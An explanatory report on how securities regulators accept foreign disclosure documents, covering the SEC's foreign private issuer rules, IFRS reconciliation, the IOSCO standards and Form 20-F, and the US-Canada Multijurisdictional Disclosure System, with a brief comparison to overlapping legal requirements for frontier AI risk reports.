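# Accepting foreign disclosure documents: the US–Canada system, IFRS in US filings, and frontier AI reports

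## What it means to accept a foreign disclosure document

Securities regulators require companies that sell shares or bonds to the public to publish information about themselves. A company that raises money in two countries must follow two sets of rules, and it may have to describe the same business twice, on different forms and sometimes with different figures. Acceptance is a regulator's decision that a document or standard from another jurisdiction satisfies the regulator's own disclosure requirement, and it can spare the company some of this work. The issuer is the company or other body whose securities investors buy. The home regulator is the authority whose rules the issuer followed when it wrote the document, and the host regulator is the authority that decides whether to accept it.

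The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has decided several times since 1991 whether to accept foreign disclosure documents, and the European Union has done the same for American accounts. Lawmakers who want written reports on the risks of advanced AI models now face a similar choice.

### Why issuers must publish

The American rules begin with the Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the crash of 1929. *The Laws That Govern the Securities Industry*, an SEC guide for investors, lists the Act's two basic objectives as ensuring that investors receive financial and other significant information about securities on public sale, and prohibiting sellers from deceiving them. The regulator makes the issuer disclose the facts and leaves the buyer to judge whether the investment is a good one.

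The main document for a public sale is the prospectus, which describes the issuer, its finances and the securities on offer. A prospectus becomes outdated, and people who buy from other investors years later need newer facts, so the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 also requires regular reports. American companies have had to file annual reports since 1935 and quarterly ones since 1970.

The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal to let domestic companies report every six months instead of every three, gives reasons to require disclosure even though companies with good news would share it anyway. Managers who fear for their jobs may withhold bad news. One company's figures also help investors value its rivals, but the company has little reason to consider that benefit when deciding how much to publish. And some traders have other sources of information, such as satellite images of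 retailers, while everyone else waits for the report. The SEC cites a 2023 study in which Robert Stoumbos found that this gap in knowledge grows steadily after an earnings announcement until the next one narrows it.

Investors who know less about a company tend to demand a higher return, which lowers what the company is worth to them. Suppose, for illustration, that investors expect a company to yield 10 a year for ever and demand a return of 10%. The company is worth 100 to them. If thinner reporting makes them demand 10.5%, its value falls to about 95, and it would have to save 0.5 a year in reporting costs to get back to 100. A host regulator faces the same trade-off when it considers dropping a requirement for foreign issuers, and the saving is much easier to observe than the change in the return investors demand.

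### What a second set of documents costs

Much of the cost of reporting is staff time. One company told a business association in 2019 that its quarterly report took five full-time employees, a review team of eight and a disclosure committee of thirteen, according to comments the SEC collected. Companies also pay lawyers, outside accountants and auditors. An issuer listed in two countries can reuse some of this work, but where the accounting rules differ, it must measure the same transactions a second time and have auditors check the result.

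There are many estimates of the extra cost, but they are rough. Charlie McCreevy, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, wanted the US to stop requiring European companies to restate their accounts. In July 2005 he cited estimates of $5 million to $10 million a year for each of about 250 European issuers, as the accounting news site IAS Plus reported in *Commissioner McCreevy talks about reconciliation* (2005). A December speech excerpted in IAS Plus' *EC financial reporting strategy* gave a range of $1 million to $10 million for the largest companies. In IAS Plus' *EU ambassador to USA says convergence is 'urgent'*, the EU's ambassador to Washington gave the $5 million to $10 million figure for "some" companies.

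These versions lead to very different totals. If all 250 issuers paid $5 million to $10 million, the total was $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion a year. If only the largest paid close to that much, it was far smaller. IAS Plus' *Commissioner updates EU Parliament on accounting matters* (2007) reports that McCreevy later passed on an estimate of €2.5 billion in savings for EU companies, which is more than the highest of these totals for one year. The officials who quoted these numbers were campaigning for the change. We can safely conclude little more than that the duplicate work cost large issuers millions of dollars a year.

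### Who counts as foreign

American law does not treat every company with a foreign address as foreign. The lighter rules go to the foreign private issuer. The SEC's *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025), a paper asking for public comment, sets out the test. An issuer organised abroad, other than a government, has the status unless US residents hold more than 50% of its voting securities and at least one of these is also true:

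- US citizens or residents make up a majority of its executive officers or of its directors.
- More than 50% of its assets are in the United States.
- It runs its business principally from the United States.

An Irish company with 70% of its votes held by Americans is a foreign private issuer if its managers, directors, assets and head office are all in Europe. It loses that status if it moves its head office to Boston. An Irish company with a Boston head office but only 45% of its votes held by Americans keeps the status, because the location of its managers, directors, assets and head office matters only when Americans hold more than half the votes. Companies already reporting to the SEC repeat the test every year.

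Foreign private issuers have lighter reporting requirements than domestic companies. Most file their annual report on Form 20-F, which is due four months after the financial year ends, while domestic companies have 60 to 90 days. They file no quarterly reports. Between annual reports, they must give the SEC only the information that they publish, or must publish, under home law or stock exchange rules, or that they send to shareholders. For the financial year 2023, the SEC counted 967 issuers filing on Form 20-F, with a combined market value of about $9 trillion.

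The SEC has made allowances of this kind since 1935. That July, it explained that laws and practices differed so much between countries that "it was necessary to introduce great flexibility in the requirements". It also observed that few foreign companies had shares on American exchanges, and that their main market was rarely in the United States. Later versions of the rules also rested on the belief that most of these issuers faced meaningful disclosure duties at home.

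The foreign private issuer test counts American holders and American business contacts, so a company can pass it with almost all its trading in New York and very light duties at home. That is why the SEC asked in 2025 whether the definition was still appropriate. In 2026, the SEC largely left foreign private issuers out of a package of reforms until it finished that review, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained in *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime*.

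Leniency may also help investors, an argument the SEC set out again in *Acceptance from Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2007). Investors need the same basic information from foreign and domestic issuers, which favors identical rules, but such rules may keep foreign issuers away. Americans who want the shares would then have to buy them on foreign markets, perhaps with less disclosure than the SEC would have obtained under more lenient rules. The strength of this argument depends on how many issuers the full rules would drive away.

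### Reconciliation, with an example

Conflicts between two countries' filing rules are most visible in the accounts. Domestic US issuers must use US GAAP, the American accounting standards. Many other countries use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London. A reconciliation is a schedule that starts from the profit and equity in the foreign accounts, quantifies each material difference and arrives at the US GAAP figures.

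Imagine a manufacturer that reports a profit of 100 and equity of 1,000 under IFRS. Ignoring tax, three differences matter.

The first is development spending. IFRS requires a company to record the cost of developing a product as an asset once the project meets certain tests, and then spread that cost over later years. US GAAP generally requires the company to expense the cost immediately. Under IFRS, the manufacturer recorded 12 of this year's spending as an asset and charged 4 for earlier projects, so its profit is 8 lower under US GAAP.

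The company had also written down some inventory, which then recovered 3 of its value. IFRS requires the company to add the 3 back to profit, but US GAAP forbids this.

The adjustment for property goes in the other direction. IFRS lets a company carry buildings at current value, and this company does so, which raises its yearly depreciation by 5. US GAAP keeps buildings at historical cost, so converting to it adds the 5 back to profit and removes the whole increase in value from equity.

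| | Profit | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| Under IFRS | 100 | 1,000 |
| Development spending | −8 | −40 |
| Recovery in inventory value | −3 | −3 |
| Revalued buildings | +5 | −75 |
| Under US GAAP | 94 | 882 |

Both columns describe the same company in the same year. The profit figures differ by 6%, partly because the individual differences offset one another, and the equity figures differ by almost 12%. An investor comparing the manufacturer with an American rival would want the bottom row.

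The SEC first asked foreign issuers in 1967 to disclose material accounting differences and, where practicable, their effect. In 1982 it began requiring a full schedule in annual reports as well as offering documents; until then, a description in words was enough for the annual report. When the SEC proposed to drop the schedule for IFRS accounts, Ciesielski (2007), an accounting analyst, objected. He told the US Senate's banking committee that investors would struggle to estimate the differences themselves and might mark down the shares as a result. In the example above, a patient analyst could get close, because IFRS requires notes on development assets, reversed write-downs and the value of revalued buildings under historical cost. The objection is stronger for differences on which IFRS requires no such note.

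### Three things a host regulator can accept

Authorities in the United States commonly accept documents prepared for another domestic authority in place of their own. New Hampshire lets certain finance companies submit their SEC reports instead of the financial statements the state otherwise requires, and Florida does something similar for utilities, as the SEC noted in 2026. An authority that accepts a foreign document has to take more on trust, and how much depends on what it accepts.

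A host regulator can accept a whole document written to another country's rules. Under the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System (MJDS), which the SEC adopted in June 1991, eligible Canadian issuers can meet certain US registration and reporting requirements with documents written to Canadian rules, and eligible US issuers can do the reverse in Canada. The host regulator gives up its own disclosure requirements for these documents, so if the home regulator later drops a requirement, the host country's investors lose that information too.

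Israel goes as far as letting companies listed both there and in the US or Britain report solely under the foreign law. According to the Israel Securities Authority, lawmakers knew that Israeli companies abroad received exemptions from the full American rules, and chose not to require more. The US can therefore exempt an Israeli company from some of its rules on the assumption that the company reports under Israeli law, while Israel exempts the same company because it reports under US law. The SEC added that such deference does not necessarily mean that a country's own rules are weak.

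In November 2007 the SEC decided to accept foreign private issuers' accounts prepared under IFRS as issued by the IASB, without a reconciliation to US GAAP. The issuer must still complete the US form and provide the information it requires about the issuer's business, risks and lawsuits. Only the rules for measuring profit and equity come from IFRS. For these, the SEC relies on the body that writes the standard and on the auditors and regulators who make sure companies apply it.

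This sort of acceptance need not be mutual. In 2005, McCreevy spoke of each side accepting the other's system as equivalent, so that a company could operate abroad under its home rules (IAS Plus, *McCreevy discusses convergence, equivalence*, 2005). But the SEC moved first, and McCreevy acknowledged that Europe's decision on US GAAP was still a year away (Accountancy Age, *EU may have to accept US GAAP next year*). That decision came in December 2008.

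Regulators can agree to ask foreign issuers the same questions. In September 1998 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the regulators' global association, endorsed a common set of disclosure standards for foreign issuers. A year later, the SEC rewrote Form 20-F to match. An issuer still files separately in each host country, but it can reuse its answers, and each regulator keeps full control of the filings it receives. This saves the issuer work only as long as countries don't add questions of their own.

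| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1933 | Congress passes the Securities Act |
| 1935 | The SEC issues its first rules for foreign issuers |
| 1982 | The SEC adopts the full reconciliation requirement |
| 1983 | The SEC sets the basis of today's foreign private issuer test |
| 1991 | The SEC adopts the MJDS |
| 1998 | IOSCO endorses common disclosure standards |
| 1999 | The SEC rewrites Form 20-F to match them |
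| 2007 | The SEC accepts IFRS accounts without reconciliation |
| 2008 | The EU accepts accounts under US GAAP |
| 2025 | The SEC asks whether its foreign private issuer test still fits |

### Why the question arises for AI

A frontier AI report is any document that the law requires a developer to write about the risks and safeguards of a highly capable AI model. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have each created such a requirement. Only a few companies build these models, and they tend to offer the same model in many places at once, so the requirements fall largely on the same firms. A developer that has tested a model's usefulness in cyberattacks may have to present the same results to several authorities under different definitions and deadlines. To reduce this repetition, an authority could accept a report written for another authority, accept a foreign standard for the underlying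 tests, or agree with other authorities on a common template.

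## Agreeing on a common form: the IOSCO standards and Form 20-F

A host regulator will find it hard to judge a foreign document that covers different topics from the regulator's own form, in a different order and under different headings. If both countries use the same list of disclosure items, the regulator can see item by item where the two sets of rules differ. IOSCO's 1998 standards are such a list, and the SEC based its new Form 20-F on them.

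### Who wrote the list

IOSCO's Technical Committee drafted the standards. Its members were 16 agencies, including the SEC, that regulated some of the world's largest and most international markets. According to the SEC's February 1999 proposal, *International Disclosure Standards*, the work began in 1987 with a study of multinational share offerings. In 1989 IOSCO recommended that regulators make it easier to use a single disclosure document, "whether by harmonization of standards, reciprocity or otherwise". Harmonization means that countries adopt the same rules, and reciprocity means that they accept documents prepared under each other's rules.

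The committee chose harmonization. It compared its members' existing requirements, looked for topics they could agree on and wrote a standard for each. It then consulted IOSCO's Emerging Markets Committee and, in May 1998, the wider membership. IOSCO endorsed the standards that September, 11 years after the first study, even though the members had national rules to compare from the start. Agreeing on a common template for frontier AI reports, which does not yet exist, could also take years.

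IOSCO cannot bind its members. It recommended that they accept documents containing the listed information, and many had to change their rules to do so.

### What the list covers and what it leaves out

The first part of IOSCO's *International Disclosure Standards for Cross-Border Offerings and Initial Listings by Foreign Issuers* (1998) contains ten items.

| Item | Examples of what the issuer discloses |
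|---|---|
| 1. Directors, senior management and advisers | Names, addresses and recent auditors |
| 2. Offer statistics and timetable | Size, price and dates of the offer |
| 3. Key information | Five years of selected financial data, use of the money raised, risk factors |
| 4. Information on the company | History, products, markets and property |
| 5. Operating and financial review | Management's explanation of results and trends |
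| 6. Directors, senior management and employees | Pay, experience and shareholdings |
| 7. Major shareholders and related parties | Large holdings, and deals with insiders |
| 8. Financial information | Three years of audited accounts, lawsuits |
| 9. The offer and listing | Past share prices, underwriters and expenses |
| 10. Additional information | Articles of association, major contracts, taxes |

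Item 8 requires audited accounts, but IOSCO left each host country to decide which accounting and auditing standards to allow. A foreign issuer in the United States therefore still had to reconcile its accounts to US GAAP. Several commenters on the SEC's proposal thought that common accounting standards mattered more than a common form. But this separation let a host regulator change which accounting standards it accepted without revising the other disclosure items, as the SEC did when it accepted IFRS accounts in 2007.

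The standards apply to shares that companies sell for cash or list on an exchange. They do not cover takeovers, investment funds, companies with no operating history, the news that listed companies must publish between reports, or ordinary bonds. IOSCO wrote separate principles for ordinary bonds in 2007, when more retail investors were buying them, according to the FSB, an international body that monitors the financial system (FSB, 2007).

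The second part of the document gives examples, under 20 headings, of additional requirements in individual countries. Hong Kong wanted a valuation of all the issuer's land and buildings. France wanted a French auditor to vouch for the translation of the accounts. The countries' rules on forecasts differed widely. Luxembourg required three years of forecasts from a company that could not show three years of accounts, while Hong Kong required accountants to examine any profit forecast that a company published. Japan neither required nor prohibited forecasts. The SEC encouraged them, and American law gave some protection to companies whose forecasts had a reasonable basis but turned out wrong.

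Countries also differed on which facts are material, meaning important enough that the issuer must disclose them even if no specific item covers them. In Ontario, a material fact was one that would significantly affect the price or value of the securities. American courts ask whether a reasonable investor would think the fact significantly altered the total mix of available information. Suppose a company learns that its finance director has padded expense claims by a trivial sum. The share price might barely move, so the Ontario test might not require disclosure. Under the American test, a reasonable investor might still want to know, because the finance director prepares the accounts. Issuers applying different tests can therefore complete the same ten items honestly and disclose different facts.

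### From IOSCO's text to Form 20-F

The final version of the SEC's *International Disclosure Standards* (Release 33-7745, September 1999) replaced most of the old Form 20-F with ten items that follow IOSCO's. The SEC kept IOSCO's wording as far as it could, so that foreign issuers would recognise the form as a national version of a text that other countries also accepted.

The SEC kept some American requirements as well, including the reconciliation and a discussion of market risk, such as possible losses from a change in interest rates. IOSCO had left out market risk because there was no international consensus on it. The SEC also used IOSCO's list more widely than IOSCO had intended, applying it to annual reports and to securities other than shares, and making it compulsory even for an issuer whose only foreign market was the United States.

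The SEC copied IOSCO's item on business development into Form 20-F almost unchanged. Item 4.A.4 requires the company to describe important events such as mergers, large acquisitions, changes in its products and bankruptcies. The SEC added an instruction that an annual report need only go back to the start of the last full financial year. Elsewhere in item 4, because IOSCO had excluded start-ups, the SEC required newly registering companies without operating revenue in the previous three years to describe their plans, much as American start-ups must.

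The new text was stricter about major shareholders than the old form. Form 20-F had required issuers to disclose holdings above 10%, and IOSCO lowered the threshold to 5%, which already applied to American companies. An issuer whose home country sets an even lower threshold must use that one. Home-country rules also affect pay disclosure, since an issuer must give figures for each director unless its home country does not require them and it has not published them.

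IOSCO's item 8.A.7 calls for disclosure of legal and arbitration proceedings that may significantly affect the company's financial position or profitability, or have recently done so. The SEC copied this item into Form 20-F and added that the issuer must also disclose material cases in which a director, senior manager or affiliate opposes the company, and must explain in its annual report how previously reported cases ended.

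According to IOSCO's 1998 description of the American requirement, a domestic issuer could leave out a claim mainly for damages if the amount was no more than 10% of its current assets, which are cash and other assets that it expects to turn into cash within about a year. For example, a domestic issuer with current assets of $500 million and a yearly profit of $50 million could omit a $40 million claim, because the claim is only 8% of its current assets. A foreign issuer with the same finances and a real chance of losing would have to disclose the claim, which is 80% of a year's profit. The difference is smaller in practice, because a domestic issuer is still liable if the omission makes its other statements misleading.

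Some issuers worried most about the new limit on the age of their accounts. A company could previously sell shares with audited accounts up to 18 months old, but the new limit was 15 months. If a company's financial year ended in December, its 1999 accounts became too old at the end of March 2001, but its annual report for 2000 was not due until the end of June. For up to three months, it could not sell shares in the United States unless it finished its new accounts early. The SEC kept the 18-month limit for some offers, such as those that give existing shareholders the right to buy more shares. Today's four-month deadline for the annual report cuts the gap to about a month.

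The SEC received 15 comment letters. All supported harmonization in general, but a few urged the SEC to first find out how many other countries would accept the list, or to make it optional. Some also predicted that the new form would drive foreign issuers away. The SEC replied that the form required little new information. It added that, as the regulator of one of the largest markets, it could encourage other regulators by moving quickly. But it delayed the change until September 2000, partly to confirm that the standards had international support.

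The SEC expected the average issuer to spend 30 hours learning and adapting to the new Form 20-F, and then 451 hours a year on filings, the same as before. For the 1,007 issuers it counted, that meant about 30,000 extra hours at the start and no immediate yearly saving in the United States. Any savings would have to come from filings in other countries, so they depended on how many of those countries used the IOSCO standards.

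### Who else used the list

By September 1999, the London Stock Exchange had told the SEC that it would accept documents based on the standards and would write this into its listing rules. Argentina, Italy and Mexico were adopting the standards for their domestic companies too. According to press reports that the SEC cited in its proposal, a government commission in Singapore suggested basing the disclosure rules for listed companies on the standards.

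The European Union followed in 2003 with its Prospectus Directive, which required the detailed EU rules on prospectuses to build on international standards, in particular IOSCO's. The ten headings in the directive's first annex closely match IOSCO's ten items. The directive also let a member state approve a prospectus written under the law of a non-EU country if the prospectus followed international standards, including IOSCO's, and the country's information requirements were equivalent to the EU's. Following IOSCO's standards was therefore required, but not enough, for approval by this route.

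National versions can diverge from the IOSCO standards after adoption. The SEC has since added items to Form 20-F on codes of ethics, corporate governance and cybersecurity. In 2020 it dropped the requirement for five years of selected financial data, which is part of IOSCO's item 3. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform*, proposed in November 2026, would also change Form 20-F. Each change may be sensible for American investors, but it gives an issuer more to check before reusing its American filing elsewhere.

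### Why a shared form is not acceptance

In its proposal, the SEC hoped that a document based on the standards would serve as an "international passport" to the world's capital markets. But neither IOSCO nor the SEC intended one regulator's approval to count in another country. The standards became part of American securities law, and the SEC said it would interpret and enforce them like its other rules. Its staff would continue to review foreign issuers' filings and send comments.

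Suppose a Brazilian company offers shares in London and New York with the same description of its business. The British authority approves the text, but the SEC's staff then object that the risk factors are too vague, and the company rewrites them for its American filing. It may now have to correct the British document too, because various countries require a company to publish locally any important information it has made public elsewhere. The shared list has saved the company some drafting, but the company still pays for two reviews, waits for the slower one and answers to two authorities if the document is false.

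A company with only one foreign market saves even less. The SEC reported in 2025 that the shares of most issuers filing on Form 20-F now trade almost exclusively in the United States. IOSCO designed the list for companies that raise money in several countries, but many of these filers have no second host regulator to satisfy, so they benefit only if their home country also uses the list.

Still, a host regulator has good reasons to prefer a shared form. It can question every issuer itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the home regulator having enough staff, money and independence. It can also adopt the form on its own, as the SEC did when it rewrote Form 20-F without a promise from any other country to do the same.

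The EU already went further for its own companies. Once one member state had approved a prospectus, other member states where the company sought a listing had to recognise it, subject to translation, without approving it again. Those states could still require details of how the company would publish notices to investors. IOSCO's standards did not cover offers made by EU companies solely within the EU or by Canadian and American companies using the MJDS. These companies could already take a document written for one regulator to another, so they had much less need for a common list.

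## Accepting whole documents: how the US–Canada system works

In February 1985 the SEC asked for comments on two ways to help companies sell shares in the United States, Canada and Britain at the same time. The three countries could agree on a common prospectus, or each could accept prospectuses written for the other two. Goggins (1990) reports in *Taking That First Step* that commenters overwhelmingly preferred acceptance because it was more practical. A common prospectus would have made companies easier to compare, but the countries would first have had to agree on its contents. Acceptance could begin sooner, though it gave regulators less reason to bring their rules closer together.

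### Why Canada came first

After reading the comments, the SEC began talks with Canada alone. Canada has no national securities regulator, so the SEC dealt with the commissions of Ontario and Quebec, which oversaw more than 92% of Canadian trading by value. In 1988 the three commissions signed a memorandum of understanding on enforcement, which Goggins describes as the foundation of the later proposal.

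Canadian companies were also the largest group of foreign issuers in the United States. Of the 463 foreign companies filing regular reports with the SEC, more than 240 were Canadian and only 49 were British, according to the SEC's final rule, Release 33-6902 (Federal Register, 1991). Canadian companies made 54 public offerings in the United States in 1989 and 1990, worth about $11.9 billion. The SEC knew these companies well because until 1991 it required most of them to use the same forms as American companies.

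SEC chairman Breeden (1991) gave further reasons in *Opening Statement*, on the day of the vote. Canada's capital markets were well developed, and it had a strong regulatory tradition. Its disclosure rules differed from the American ones in detail but had the same purpose of giving investors enough information to make an informed decision. Breeden put most weight on Canada's accounting and auditing standards and described the system as "reciprocity based on quality of reporting and disclosure".

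The SEC also worried about Americans who already owned Canadian shares. Companies sometimes offer shareholders the right to buy new shares, often at a discount. To avoid registering with the SEC, some foreign companies left American holders out of these offers or gave them cash worth less than the right. Accepting the Canadian document gave Canadian companies less reason to exclude Americans.

The SEC and the two Canadian commissions published their first proposals in July 1989. The SEC received 35 comment letters and issued a revised version in October 1990 that also covered mergers. It received 34 more letters on that version. The SEC voted for the system on May 30, 1991, and the rules took effect in both countries on July 1. The SEC hoped to extend the system to other countries, but none has joined.

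### Which companies qualify

An issuer must be organised under Canadian law and pass the foreign private issuer test. Some forms are also open to Crown corporations, which Canadian governments own outright. The issuer must be up to date with its Canadian reports and have a record of filing them. Most forms have a size test.

Form F-10 is the main form for selling shares. The SEC staff's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) shows that the form's requirements are now much looser than in 1991.

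| Test for Form F-10 | 1991 | Staff manual, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting history in Canada | 36 months | 12 months |
| Market value of all equity shares | C$360 million | No test |
| Public float | C$75 million | $75 million |

Public float is the market value of the shares held by outsiders. The 1991 rules excluded the holdings of anyone with more than 10% of the equity. If a company had shares worth C$400 million and its founder held C$350 million of them, its float was C$50 million, which was too small for it to use Form F-10.

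The SEC justified the size test by arguing that many investors and analysts follow a large company, so its share price should reflect all the public information about it, and a gap in one document would matter less. Breeden said the SEC had derived the threshold from Form F-3, a short form for established foreign issuers, which required a market value of $300 million and three years of reports to the SEC.

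In November 1993 the SEC considered amendments to let more companies use the system. Under the current tests, a company with C$200 million of widely held shares can qualify after a year of Canadian reporting. Fewer analysts are likely to follow a company that size, which makes the argument from market prices weaker than it was in 1991. The case for accepting these documents therefore depends more on the quality of Canadian rules and supervision.

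### Choosing a form

Each form is a cover for Canadian documents, and the type of transaction determines which one the issuer can use.

| Form | Use | Main conditions beyond Canadian status |
|---|---|---|
| F-7 | Offering new shares to existing shareholders | 36 months of reporting, 12 months on a Canadian exchange, no size test |
| F-8 | Paying with securities in a takeover or merger | As for F-7, usually with a float of C$75 million, and US holders below 25% |
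| F-80 | Same as F-8 | As for F-8, but US holders below 40% |
| F-9 (withdrawn) | Selling highly rated bonds and preferred shares | A size test only if buyers could convert the securities into others |
| F-10 | Selling most types of securities, including ordinary shares | 12 months of reporting, float of $75 million |
| 40-F | Filing annual reports, or registering securities for a US listing | Usually, eligibility for F-10 |

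The SEC made Form F-7 widely available because it wanted American shareholders to receive rights offers. It barred holders from transferring the rights within the United States so that small companies could not use the form to reach new American investors. Shareholders can still sell the shares they buy with the rights.

Forms F-8 and F-80 are almost identical. There are two because the SEC and state securities regulators disagreed over how large a share American holders could have. The SEC had proposed a ceiling of 20% and then settled on 40%, but the state regulators would accept no more than 25%. With a separate form for deals above 25%, a state could review those deals without having to check every Canadian takeover.

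The SEC withdrew Form F-9 at the end of 2012, partly because the form relied on credit ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required the SEC to replace such rules, as the law firm Paul Weiss explained in *SEC Rescission of Form F-9* (2011). The form had also become less useful because its users did not have to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP, as Form F-10 required, and Canada's move to IFRS in 2011 largely ended that requirement. Most users could switch to Form F-10, but Mondaq's *SEC Proposes to Eliminate MJDS Form F-9* (2011) warned that some might not qualify. For example, a company that has sold bonds but no shares to the public lacks the public float that Form F-10 requires.

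Bloomenthal and Wolff (1992), in *The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System and Other Cross-Border Offerings*, complained that some differences between the SEC's forms for cross-border deals "defy rationalization". The looser tests for Form F-10 created another such difference. A company now needs only 12 months of Canadian reports to sell shares to the public on Form F-10, but 36 months to sell them only to its existing shareholders on Form F-7.

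### From the Canadian prospectus to the US sale

The issuer writes its prospectus to Canadian rules, puts a US cover page on it and files it with the SEC. It can leave out passages that matter only to Canadian buyers. On most forms it must describe any promise to cover its directors' legal liabilities, which Canadian law did not require it to disclose. It must also warn American buyers that they may owe Canadian tax, that they may have to pursue people and assets in Canada if the issuer breaks securities law, and that its accounts follow Canadian accounting standards. Most forms also require the issuer to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers.

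The Canadian regulator reviews the document as usual. The SEC generally doesn't review it unless its staff have reason to believe there is a problem.

A registration statement must become effective before the issuer can sell the securities in the United States. Forms F-7, F-8 and F-80 become effective as soon as the issuer files them. Form F-10 does too if the issuer is selling in both countries at once and hasn't marked the document as preliminary. Any SEC review would therefore usually come after sales could begin.

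An issuer can also use Form F-10 to sell only in the United States, but it must still file the document with a Canadian regulator. It then chooses an effective date at least seven days after filing, or earlier if the Canadian regulator clears the document sooner. The SEC wanted to give Canadian staff time to raise concerns and to avoid encouraging companies to skip registration in Canada.

After the sale, the issuer files its annual report on Form 40-F. The report contains the issuer's audited accounts, management's discussion of the results, and its Canadian annual information form, which describes the business. The issuer must file these documents with the SEC on the same day it files them in Canada. It sends other important news to the SEC promptly on Form 6-K.

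Some commenters feared that investors could call a Canadian document misleading just because it left out something the SEC's other forms require. The SEC replied in the 1991 release that it was in effect adopting the Canadian requirements as its own. An issuer therefore meets the American disclosure requirements if it follows the Canadian ones in good faith, as Canadian regulators interpret them, but breaking a Canadian requirement also breaks an identical American one. Investors can still sue for fraud in the United States.

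But Canadian regulators can exempt a company from their own rules. If a company prepares no Canadian prospectus for a public offering because of an exemption, it cannot use the system for that offering.

The SEC wrote more detailed conditions for takeovers. Bidders for a Canadian company can generally follow Canadian rules in the United States if Americans hold less than 40% of the shares. A bidder can lose this option if a Canadian regulator exempts it from a protection that the Williams Act, the US law on takeover bids, would otherwise require, though it can then ask the SEC for permission to proceed. The SEC also asked for copies of all requests for Canadian exemptions, so that its staff could object before the bid went ahead. It did not expect to object to minor exemptions, such as one from translating documents into French.

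### What the SEC kept

The SEC can still halt an offering, and several of its rules apply whatever the prospectus contains. The issuer must still follow American rules on delivering the prospectus to buyers and advertising the sale. Investment funds that must register under US law cannot use the system.

The SEC accepted audits done to Canadian standards, but required the auditor to meet American rules on independence from the client. In a company's first filing, the American independence rules applied only to the latest financial year, and Canadian ones were enough for earlier years. Otherwise, a company whose auditor had also done work that American rules prohibit might have had to pay for new audits of old accounts.

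In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC's staff manual lists several requirements under this law that apply to companies filing on Form 40-F:

- Senior executives must certify the report.
- The company must report on its controls over financial reporting, and larger companies generally need an auditor's opinion on them too.
- It must disclose whether its audit committee has a financial expert and whether its senior officers have a code of ethics.
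- It must disclose what it pays its auditor.

Domestic companies and other foreign issuers face similar requirements, so the MJDS saves an issuer none of this work. According to the manual, SEC staff also review MJDS issuers' filings under the Act as they do any other company's. A Canadian company can therefore sell shares without SEC review but later receive questions from SEC staff about its annual report.

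### The reconciliation that was meant to expire

In 1991 the SEC accepted Canadian accounts without a reconciliation to US GAAP on every new registration form except F-10. Breeden explained that comparing companies' earnings matters less to buyers of highly rated bonds than to people choosing between shares.

Form F-10 required a fuller reconciliation than annual reports on Form 40-F did. It followed item 18 of Form 20-F, which at the time required an issuer to quantify the differences and provide the other information US GAAP calls for, such as results by line of business. Annual reports on Form 40-F had to follow only item 17, which covered the differences in profit and the main balance sheet figures.

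Breeden proposed ending both requirements after two years, by which time the SEC would know more about their costs and benefits. The requirements were due to expire on July 1, 1993.

In April 1993 the SEC proposed to keep the reconciliation requirement, which was due to expire. Its staff then published a survey of foreign issuers' reconciliations, which found that Canadian and American accounting still differed significantly, based on the frequency and size of Canadian companies' adjustments. All six comment letters favored dropping at least part of the requirement. Three mentioned extra costs or burdens, but none gave specific data. The SEC concluded that the benefits to investors outweighed the costs, and it cancelled the expiry in Release 33-7004, which it published in the Federal Register (1993) on the day the requirement would have ended.

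The survey supported the SEC's claim that the two sets of figures differed, but it did not measure how much investors gained from seeing the differences. The SEC also had no figures for what the reconciliation cost. The expiry date forced the SEC to make a decision, but nobody had collected the data needed to compare costs and benefits.

The reconciliation requirement was meant to last two years but lasted almost twenty, until changes to other rules mostly removed it. Form F-10 relies on Form 20-F for its reconciliation rules, so the SEC's 2007 decision to accept IFRS accounts also applied to companies using the MJDS. Few of them benefited immediately, because most still used Canadian standards. Canada then moved to IFRS for financial years starting on or after January 1, 2011, according to *51-102F2* (2011), a form from British Columbia's securities regulator, the BCSC. Companies that used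 IFRS as issued by the IASB no longer had to reconcile, and those that already used US GAAP had nothing to reconcile.

### A miner sells shares in both countries

A hypothetical copper mining company is based in British Columbia and listed in Toronto. It has reported to Canadian regulators for five years and uses IFRS. Its shares are worth C$300 million, of which outsiders hold C$200 million. Its managers, directors, mines and head office are all in Canada, so it is a foreign private issuer.

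In 1991 the miner would have been too small for Form F-10, because its shares were worth less than C$360 million, but it qualifies under the current tests. It now wants to sell new shares in Canada and, for the first time, in the United States. A foreign company ordinarily uses Form F-1 for its first US share sale, then files annual reports on Form 20-F.

| Step | MJDS | Ordinary route |
|---|---|---|
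| Prospectus | The Canadian prospectus, filed on Form F-10 with US additions | A Canadian prospectus and a US one on Form F-1 |
| Description of the mines | Canadian rules | Canadian rules in one document, SEC rules in the other |
| Accounts | IFRS, no reconciliation | IFRS, no reconciliation |
| Review before the sale | Canadian regulator | Canadian regulator and SEC |
| Start of US sales | When the miner files the final Form F-10 | When the SEC declares the Form F-1 effective |
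| Annual report | Form 40-F, on the day of the Canadian filing | Form 20-F, within four months of the year end |
| Audited accounts in the annual report | Usually two years | Usually three years |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certifications | Required | Required |

Under the MJDS, the miner first files a preliminary prospectus in Canada and the same text with the SEC on a Form F-10 marked as preliminary. Its underwriters can then approach investors in both countries. If the Canadian regulator asks for a clearer account of what a new mine shaft will cost, the miner rewrites the passage and the regulator clears the prospectus. The miner then files the final version with the SEC, and it becomes effective immediately.

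On the ordinary route, SEC staff may also have questions, perhaps about the cost of cleaning up an old site. The miner has to answer them, amend its Form F-1 and probably correct the Canadian prospectus. If the price of copper falls in the meantime, investors may no longer pay what the miner hoped for its shares. The 1991 release mentions the risk that good market conditions may last only a short time.

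For a company selling shares to new investors, the MJDS has saved drafting and review time, but the accounting requirements have been the same as on the ordinary route. If the miner had sold its shares in 2005, it would have used Canadian standards and needed a reconciliation on either form.

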